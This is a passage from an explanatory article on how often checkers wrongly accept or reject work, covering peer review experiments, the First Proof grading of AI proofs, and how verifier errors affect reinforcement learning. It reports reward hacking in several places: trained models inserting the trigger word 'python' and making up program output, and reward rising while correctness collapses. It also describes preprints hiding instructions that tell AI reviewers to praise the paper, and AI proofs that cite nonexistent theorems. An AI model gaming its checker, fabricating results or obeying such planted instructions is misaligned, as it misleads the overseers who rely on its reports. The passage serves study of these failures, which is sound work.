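- They give the same paper to two separate groups. When the verdicts differ, one group must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't reveal which.

### Planted errors

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

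Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?*, tested whether training helps reviewers find errors and found that it had only a slight effect. They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Some reviewers received training after the first paper and others didn't. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third.

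A journal normally uses several reviewers, who don't all miss the same things. If each independently finds 29% of the major errors, three reviewers together still miss about 36%, or about three of the nine. The real figure is probably higher, since reviewers tend to find the same conspicuous errors. For example, over 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed the biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

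A reviewer who misses most of the errors in a paper can still reject it, because finding one serious error is enough reason to. These experiments therefore show how much reviewers overlook, but they don't give a value for α.

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fake paper to 304 open-access journals. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. Its own graph contradicted its claim that larger doses had a larger effect, and the comparison cells hadn't received the same treatment as the others. By the time Bohannon published the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so α, the rate of accepting a flawed paper, was 62% among the journals that decided.

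But about 60% of those decisions showed no sign of review. Among the 106 journals that clearly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it. Reviewers at 36 journals pointed out scientific problems, and editors at 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway, so some of the false acceptances were the editors' fault.

Bohannon's figure doesn't apply to journals in general. Many of the 304 journals came from a list of publishers already suspected of printing anything for a fee, and Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals for comparison. A journal that charges authors on acceptance also has a financial reason to accept papers, which the BMJ's reviewers didn't have.

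### What became of rejected papers

False rejections are harder to measure, because nobody can write a paper that is certain to deserve acceptance. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, instead followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, which accepted about 6% of them. Of the 1,008, 808 were eventually published, and the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

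On average, though, the journals' judgments predicted citations fairly well. Rejected manuscripts that had been reviewed went on to receive more citations than those editors had rejected without review, and manuscripts with better reviews received more than those with worse ones. The failures were among the most cited papers, which may look odd because they are novel.

Citation counts are a poor measure of whether a paper is correct, because researchers also cite papers that are famous for being wrong, and a correct paper on a narrow subject may get few citations. Authors also often revise a paper after a rejection, so the version that succeeded may not be the one the journal turned down.

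In a 1982 study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 psychology articles to the journals that had published them a few years before, using invented authors and institutions. Three journals recognized the resubmission. Eight of the other nine rejected the article, mostly citing serious flaws in its methods. These eight journals were wrong either to accept the articles or to reject them later, but the experiment doesn't show which.

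Some of the rejections in these studies weren't mistakes by the journal's own standard. A journal that can print only a small share of what it receives has to reject sound work. If 60% of submissions are sound and there is room for 25%, an editor who accepts only sound papers will still reject 58% of the sound ones. These journals also ask reviewers to judge whether a paper is important, new and suited to the readership, and reviewers often reject papers on those grounds without finding anything wrong.

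An overseer who wants to know if a result is correct should give little weight to a rejection by a selective venue, because such venues also reject correct papers that they consider unimportant. Journals such as PLOS One ask reviewers to judge technical soundness and not importance, so they don't reject correct papers for that reason, though their reviewers can still make mistakes.

### Two committees for one paper

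NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014 with about 170 of its 1,678 submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

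| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Papers rejected by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If both committees in 2021 had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, which is closer to the random figure than to zero.

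If every paper either deserved acceptance or didn't, exactly one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because both committees can be wrong about the same paper.

The results put almost no limit on how those mistakes divide between false acceptances and false rejections. If the two committees' mistakes are independent, two very different conferences would have produced the same acceptance and disagreement rates:

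| | Every acceptance is right | Every rejection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that deserve acceptance | 46% | 9% |
| α | 0% | 15% |
| β | 51% | 0% |
| Accepted papers that deserve it | 100% | 40% |

In the left-hand column, good papers are plentiful and the committees reject half of them, while in the right-hand column, good papers are rare and most accepted papers should have been rejected. Anyone who quotes the 50.6% as proof that NeurIPS accepts bad papers, or that it rejects good ones, is making an assumption about how common good papers are.

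Beygelzimer and colleagues gathered some evidence on the causes by showing committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asking for comments. They received responses for 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the leaders said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own verdict, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. In those cases, the committee that accepted the paper was presumably wrong.

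Cortes and Lawrence looked up what had happened to the 2014 papers. Higher review scores were correlated with more citations among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but poor at recognising good ones.

The 2021 results fit this. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. If the conference had accepted only the papers picked for special presentations, 89% of those chosen by one committee would have been rejected by the other. A stricter threshold lowers α, as it did in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, only if the scores still separate good papers from bad ones at the top of the range.

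Reviewers were just as inconsistent at flagging papers for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

In 2021, authors whose papers were duplicated knew that they had two chances, and some put all their effort into answering the friendlier reviewers. This probably made the verdicts differ slightly more than they would have otherwise.

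### Experts and difficult answers

Expert reviewers can approve wrong answers even when they judge only correctness and don't have to weigh importance or fit. Specialists wrote the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for AI systems, and expert reviewers approved them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human experts and an AI system that searches the literature to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* estimates that published evidence directly contradicts 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The exam's organisers then commissioned their own review of a similar subset and put the figure at about 18%.

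One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all matter. The approved answer was oganesson, an element that physicists make a few atoms at a time and that decays in under a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson isn't part of the Earth's matter in any normal sense, and that chemists expect it to be a solid rather than a gas.

Reviewers had little chance of catching such mistakes, since the instructions didn't require them to verify an answer fully if that would take more than about five minutes. The organisers also kept a question only if leading AI models failed to give the approved answer. This made questions with wrong approved answers more likely to be kept, because a model that answered correctly would be marked as failing.

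Suppose that 5% of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong answers, and that models get 80% of the others right. The screening removes 760 good questions and none of the 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 21% before review begins. The reviewers may have had an ordinary α but faced a high base rate of wrong answers because of the screening.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and models find errors that experts have already located. It collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each judge had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify what was wrong with it.

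In judging 222 answers to hard medical questions, a single clinician had an F1 score of 0.548 and the best model had 0.937. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. The clinician did only a little better than a judge who accepted everything, who would score 0.44 because 62 of the answers were correct and 160 were flawed. F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. A score of 0.548 could come from accepting every right answer and 64% of the wrong ones, or from rejecting 40% of the right answers and accepting 23% of the wrong ones.

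Three clinicians voting together did much better than that clinician, though on a different task. Their majority vote on individual sentences about surgery scored 0.940, while the best model scored 0.936. Single experts also slightly outscored the models on Lojban and law. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Judges often reached the right verdict without finding the reason for it. The clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed medical answers, and the best model did so in 80%. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program through faulty reasoning. Human experts identified the fault in 26% of these, and the best model did so in 40%. Recchia and colleagues warn that experts sometimes disagree about what the error is, and that another AI model decided whether two descriptions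 of an error matched.

### Mathematicians judging AI proofs

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) released the first ten problems in February 2026 and the answers a week later. They had no grading scheme. A problem can have many valid proofs, so a human expert has to read each submission, not just compare it with the known proof.

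Vetting the solutions was harder than the organisers had expected. They found some nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describes two typical faults in AI proofs. Some cite a published result but overstate it, and others bury a crucial mistake in a long, tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who understood the vocabulary would make such mistakes. An expert who treats fluency as a sign of competence, as is reasonable with human authors, will therefore accept too many faulty AI proofs.

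OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but judged it incorrect after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It still considered at least five of its nine other attempts likely to be right. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Google's system solved six problems, but the experts who assessed its proof for problem 8 weren't unanimous. The score is six if a majority is enough and five if every expert must agree.

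*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats OpenAI's reversal as a precedent for the company's later announcements. It argues that a reader who reports favourably on a proof should state which arguments they reconstructed and which they took on trust from the literature. Otherwise, an overseer can't tell a proof that was checked from one that only looked fine.

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and hired 30 referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how two or three of them read each of 39 solutions from four systems, without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave each solution one of four grades:

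| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

Many rejections were easy because at least five of the 19 solutions were presented as incomplete and others were attempts to prove something false. But a proof for problem 5 was presented as complete and had a serious error that a non-expert could easily have missed. It cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a negligible set of points. A proof for problem 4 derived the answer in a few lines from a theorem attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees caught this,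 though a referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the remaining steps.

The referees also noticed that the AI systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest ones. Checking a random sample of steps in such a proof would make it look better than it is.

The graders judged correctness separately from other faults. Three solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper without proper credit, one of them line by line with the same labels. The organisers believe a journal would probably have rejected that one immediately, but its mathematics was sound, so it needed only minor revisions. Judged on correctness alone, the journal's decision would have been a false rejection.

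The disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe are mostly about degree, such as whether a proof was flawless or needed small changes, or whether a failed proof deserved rejection or major revisions. The referees were far more consistent than NeurIPS reviewers, probably because correctness is less a matter of taste than importance. But they worked in the same room and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their verdicts weren't fully independent. They also had only two days, whereas reviewing a proof normally takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. Nobody planted a false proof among the 39, so the panel's α is unknown.

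In October 2026, thirty reviewers graded a third batch. Wrong answers now received negative scores, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than to submit an error (First Proof, 2026). Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

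Anthropic's Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, got nine of ten right. Penalties for wrong proofs reduce the number that reach the referees, which raises the share of correct proofs among those they review without adding to their work.

### AI authors and AI reviewers

AI systems can now write papers that pass peer review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports on three papers written entirely by AI and submitted to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The organisers had agreed to this, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored an average of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

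The paper's acceptance shows that reviewers couldn't easily tell AI work from human work, but it wasn't clearly a false acceptance. The workshop was about ideas that hadn't worked, and the paper reported one. It had some faults, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong authors, and its creators didn't think it good enough for the main conference. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do.

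Invented references are better evidence of false acceptance, at least for the reference list. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported more than 100 of them in about 50 papers, around 1% of those NeurIPS had accepted the previous year. Several reviewers had read each paper, and apparently none had looked up the invented references. A false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but an author who didn't check the references may not have checked the results.

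Reviewers also use AI, which misses real errors and reports false ones. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave models 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's reports matched one. Some of the other reports may have identified real errors that nobody had recorded, but many were clearly false alarms.

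Later that year, *To Err Is Human*, by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, reported much better results with a checker built on GPT-5. Human experts examined 316 mistakes it had reported in machine-learning papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's, because Bianchi and colleagues counted any objective mistake, including a slip in a formula or a table, while the earlier study counted only the known serious ones. Most of a checker's reports can be correct and still give an overseer little reason to reject a paper, if most of the mistakes are trivial.

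*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) illustrates how a capable AI reviewer can accept an invalid proof or reject a valid one. It tested a verifier on two of Google's proofs for problem 7 of First Proof's first batch, one invalid and one valid. The invalid proof had a well-hidden error about multiplicity, which GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting because a counterexample is hard to find online. Mathematicians in this field also assume that the groups in the problem are linear, though such groups aren't always linear. A verifier that doesn't know this convention may report the assumption as a flaw, and so reject a valid proof or reject an invalid one for the wrong reason.

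Authors can also try to trigger false acceptances. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive comments, hidden from human readers by means such as white text.

### How panels shift the balance

The simplest way to make a panel stricter is to require unanimity, which lowers α and raises β. Unanimity suits questions of correctness better than questions of taste. If NeurIPS had required both committees to accept a paper, it would have taken 11% of the duplicated papers instead of 23%. Many of the additional rejections would have been borderline papers with nothing wrong with them.

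In 2021, NeurIPS accepted a paper sent to two committees if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. This rule let in 92 papers that NeurIPS would otherwise have rejected, while the exception for fatal flaws kept out four that one committee had accepted. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the authors had to meet conditions before their papers could appear.

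It makes sense to combine a strict rule for errors with a lenient rule for matters of taste. As with repeated AI checks of a proof, reviewers who missed an error shouldn't outvote the one who found it. When reviewers differ only in taste, there is no error to point to, and the lenient rule protects unusual papers from a single unsympathetic committee.

But a veto can reject a valid proof if the objection behind it is wrong. A poorly informed reviewer could make this mistake over the convention about linear groups. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies a way of checking objections with AI reviewers. The reviewers first propose specific errors in a proof. Then 15 votes decide whether each proposed error is substantial, and the proof fails if any one error gets enough votes. The test set contains 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems, so it can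 measure both α and β. Requiring more votes protects valid proofs but risks letting more invalid ones through.

Appeals can lower β but not α, because authors appeal against rejections and never against acceptances. At NeurIPS, authors have a week to answer the reviews and clear up any misunderstanding before the committee decides. Appeals also raise α a little, because some authors will argue well for bad papers. There is no comparable procedure for false acceptances, which come to light only if a reader objects after publication, as mathematicians did with OpenAI's proof for problem 2.

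A false rejection does less harm when the referee asks for revisions, because the author loses some months instead of the paper. First Proof gave its referees a practical test for whether a corrected proof needs another review. A revision is minor if the referee is confident that a competent mathematician could make the correction without anyone reviewing it. Otherwise it is major, and somebody has to check the proof again.

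Revision prevents fewer false acceptances than it seems to, because authors correct the errors that reviewers mention. The average reviewer in Schroter's experiment reported about three of the nine major errors. An author who fixed those three would return a paper that still had the other six, and the reviewer would have good reason to be satisfied with it.

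## What each error does when an AI is trained on the verdicts

AI developers use a checker's verdicts to train the model that produces the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that passed. As the model's answers change, the checker's error rates can change too.

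The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model. Each step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, typically between four and 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage.
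4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25. The accepted answers each get an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58. If it accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

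### Random errors

Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that it accepts every wrong answer with probability α and rejects every right one with probability β, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1−β on average and a wrong one earns α. If t is the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

expected reward = α + (1 − α − β)t

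Every answer in the group gets the same α, so subtracting the group's average removes it. This leaves the signal that a perfect checker would give, multiplied by J = 1 − α − β, which statisticians call Youden's index. Training favours right answers if J is positive, wrong answers if J is negative, and neither if J is zero.

J treats the two kinds of error alike. With α = 5% and β = 10%, J is 0.85, and swapping the two rates doesn't change it. The swap matters a lot to an overseer who draws outputs until one passes, because acceptance then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by only 9.5 instead of 18. That overseer receives a single accepted output, which the checker may have accepted by mistake. Training averages over many thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes mostly cancel out.

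In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how a model's share of wrong answers, w, changes under such a checker. This share falls at a rate proportional to Jw²(1−w)²/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, w keeps falling towards zero, so random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a checker with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This result doesn't apply to a problem the model never gets right, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

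They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the problems' test suites as error-free, flipped some of the verdicts at random, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| α | β | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
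| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as the formula predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained on noisy checkers' verdicts would eventually have caught up to the one trained on a clean checker's.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, in favour of the checker that made only false rejections. Checkers with equal J can train a model at different speeds because the third step of the method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a model is right 10% of the time, a checker with β = 70% and no false acceptances accepts 3% of its answers, and the standard deviation is 0.17. A checker with α = 70% and no false rejections accepts 73% of them, and the standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing by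 the smaller number makes the signal 2.6 times as strong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the checker with false acceptances has the advantage instead.

This calculation assumes very large groups, and small groups narrow the gap. With eight answers per problem and a 3% chance of accepting each, the checker rejects the whole group 78% of the time, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Still, false acceptances should do more harm than false rejections while a model is mostly wrong, as this one was throughout. Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, but it fails because it favours the checker with false acceptances, which did worse. They derive that late in training, the remaining error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the checker makes no false rejections, and only 1/t if it makes some.

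Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why such swaps can easily mislead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short programming tasks with 25 combinations of α and β. For each group of answers, their program tossed two biased coins. One came up with probability β and turned every pass into a fail, and the other came up with probability α and turned every fail into a pass. There are three possible results:

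- If neither coin comes up, the signal is intact. This has probability (1−α)(1−β).
- If both come up, every verdict is reversed, and so is the signal. This has probability αβ.
- If only one comes up, all answers get the same reward and the signal disappears.

The average signal is (1−α)(1−β) − αβ, which equals J. Swapping α and β changes none of the three probabilities, so the experiment can't show which error is worse, though a fixed penalty for answers without any code complicates this slightly. Even so, with rates of 5% and 50%, the model scored 1.8 points higher when false rejections were more common. With rates of 15% and 50%, it scored 2.6 points higher when false acceptances were more common. Each setting had only one run, so these differences are probably due to chance. At one point the paper advises developers to put precision first, which means keeping false acceptances rare among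 accepted answers, but its detailed analysis concludes that the data support no general preference.

The caution applies less directly to Rad and colleagues, who flipped the verdict on each answer separately, so a swap does change the signal. But a gap of 1.4 points on one small model, at one value of J, is weak evidence for a general rule.

Plesner and colleagues also found that training tolerates a lot of random error. Reversing the verdicts on 20% of groups lowered the model's best score by only 0.4 points, from 90.0%, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points. Reversing the verdicts on just 10% of individual answers lowered it by about four points, because this scrambles the ranking within a group.

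J doesn't fully predict the result of training, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and others in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 and the model should only have learned more slowly. The result can also depend on whether developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, as many do. With this penalty, the model settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance, so a lower J leads to lower accuracy however long training lasts.

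### Errors that depend on the answer

Real checkers rarely make random mistakes. A test suite with no test for the year 1900 will pass the same wrong leap-year function every time. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model trained on the verdicts can learn to produce or avoid that property.

Training an AI on a checker's verdicts can make false rejections (β) rarer and false acceptances (α) more common. Suppose a checker rejects right answers written as fractions. A model that sometimes writes decimals earns rewards for those, so training moves it towards decimals and β falls. If a checker instead accepts every answer containing the word "clearly", training moves the model towards writing "clearly", and α rises. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable if the model can produce whatever triggers it often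 enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always tell which answers were really right. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, each with four answers to 64 new problems. Both models started out right about 20% of the time. The planted errors included these:

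- **Format:** the checker rejected right answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas. In another version, it rejected those without the marker.
- **Near misses:** it accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one.
- **Keywords:** it accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", or in other runs "python".

They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems with 16 answers each:

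| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, α = 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, β = 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts near misses | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

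The systematic false rejections barely affected Qwen's final accuracy. The model first stopped writing in the format that the checker rejected, and then learned arithmetic as usual. Even a checker that rejected every right answer in English only delayed learning, although β started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words until the language-detection software no longer classified its text as English.

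Egashira and colleagues conclude that false rejections delay learning, but OLMo's results fit this less well. The model finished nine points lower when the checker required the marker, and 13 points lower with random false rejections at 50%. Longer training might have closed these gaps. The checker must also accept some form of correct answer, because the model learns nothing about a subject if every answer on it is rejected.

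With near misses, α rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, so the groups contained no differences to learn from and accuracy levelled off. Similarly, with "Certainly", the model started its answers with the word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but little was left to push it to improve.

The "python" checker did far more harm. The model learned to write a short Python program and then make up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. The checker passed every answer containing "python" but passed others only if they were right, which at the start was about one time in five. Training therefore favoured writing "python", and almost all the answers that came with it were wrong.

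The theory of random errors rules out a collapse here because the keyword checkers never rejected a right answer. That made β zero, so J = 1 − α couldn't fall below zero. J does explain the plateaus, since learning should stop as α approaches 100%. But the derivation of J assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and here one kind always passed.

### Which false acceptances a model learns to use

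Egashira and colleagues identify two factors that distinguish harmless false acceptances from those that cause a plateau or a collapse. The first is how often the model produces the trigger before training. The second, which they call the conditional advantage, is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given the answers containing the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same problems.

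They measured both factors for short phrases in the untrained model's answers, and then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a checker that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase that always passed | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Share right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
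| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"To the result" and "add the first" appear in sensible working, such as "add 740.756 to the result". The model used them more and more while still doing the arithmetic, until nearly everything passed and it stopped improving. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage, but was less than half as common at the start. The model stopped using the phrase as it learned to give right answers, which rarely contained it, so the error did no harm.

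Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even with a checker whose α was very low at the start. They also tightened the checker that accepted near misses, so that it accepted them only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Rewarding errors on only one side probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

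Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other two models had an α of zero for this one and did no damage. But this model collapsed with most of the checkers that accepted near misses. It could already get close to the right answer, so it could earn the reward without improving.

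A trigger has to be fairly reliable and easy to produce for a model to exploit it. When "python" passed only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all. A checker that accepted every answer within a certain range of lengths usually caused only a delay, because the models had difficulty hitting the range. The exception was a range around 300 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), which was about the length of their answers anyway.

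### Rising reward, falling correctness

Developers follow training by watching the average reward, which is the share of answers that the checker accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this can rise while the share of right answers falls. They assume that the checker never rejects a right answer, so the share of right answers is p(1−q), where p is the average reward and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the share of right answers falls from 35% to 33%.

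In general, correctness falls whenever p·q′ > (1−q)·p′, where p′ and q′ are the rates of change of p and q. The left side is the loss from wrong answers making up a larger share of accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing.

Whether q grows depends on two effects. Training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, an effect Moya and colleagues call hack bias. The other effect, leakage, occurs when the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely. In a task with a long answer, for example, learning to get the ending right may help a model produce both fully right answers and wrong ones that the checker accepts. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hack bias.

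In a very simple model with one adjustable number for each of three kinds of answer (right, wrong but accepted, and rejected), the formula that Moya and colleagues derive reduces to −1 + 2q, where −1 is the leakage and 2q is the hack bias. Accepted errors become more common relative to right answers when this sum is positive, which happens whenever the errors outnumber them. In a language model, the same parameters affect every kind of answer, so the threshold can be different. In one of their simulations, correctness kept rising when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

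They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass. Before the main training, they trained the model on a set of examples in which 30% were right, 30% were wrong but would pass, and 40% would fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were right.

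Somebody who saw only the rewards would have thought this training had gone almost perfectly. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect that a checker accepts wrong answers if the record contains only the problems, the answers, the verdicts and details of the model. Suppose the same checker is used in two worlds, and every answer it accepts is right in the first, but some are wrong in the second. The verdicts are the same in both worlds, so the model receives the same rewards and develops in the same way, and the records are identical. An analysis that raises an alarm in the second world must therefore raise one equally often in the first.

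By the same reasoning, nobody can use such a record to work out which accepted answers are wrong, even knowing that some are. No automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers, because a correction that removes only errors would remove only right answers if the right and wrong answers changed places. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't help. Moya and colleagues consider only false acceptances, but the argument would work just as well for rejected answers that might be right.

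The proof is about what the verdicts alone reveal, and people usually know more than that. Anyone who redoes the sum can see that −33.054 is wrong. Redoing the sum is a second check, which Moya and colleagues recommend. In their method, auditors determine whether some of the accepted answers are right. The training program then makes the wrong ones less likely, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would affect how fast acceptance grows. The digit-replacing model got 97.2% of new problems right when auditors checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

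Egashira and colleagues tried the cruder remedy of using the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to undo most of the damage from errors that had caused a plateau, but to prevent a collapse they needed it for every second step. The models usually kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Training with real checkers

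The researchers in both of these studies designed the errors themselves, and a planted keyword is much easier to exploit than most gaps in a real test suite. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used errors from a real test suite instead. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, the set of short programming tasks whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Five runs used the original tests, which number about three per task, and five used the much larger extended set of tests.

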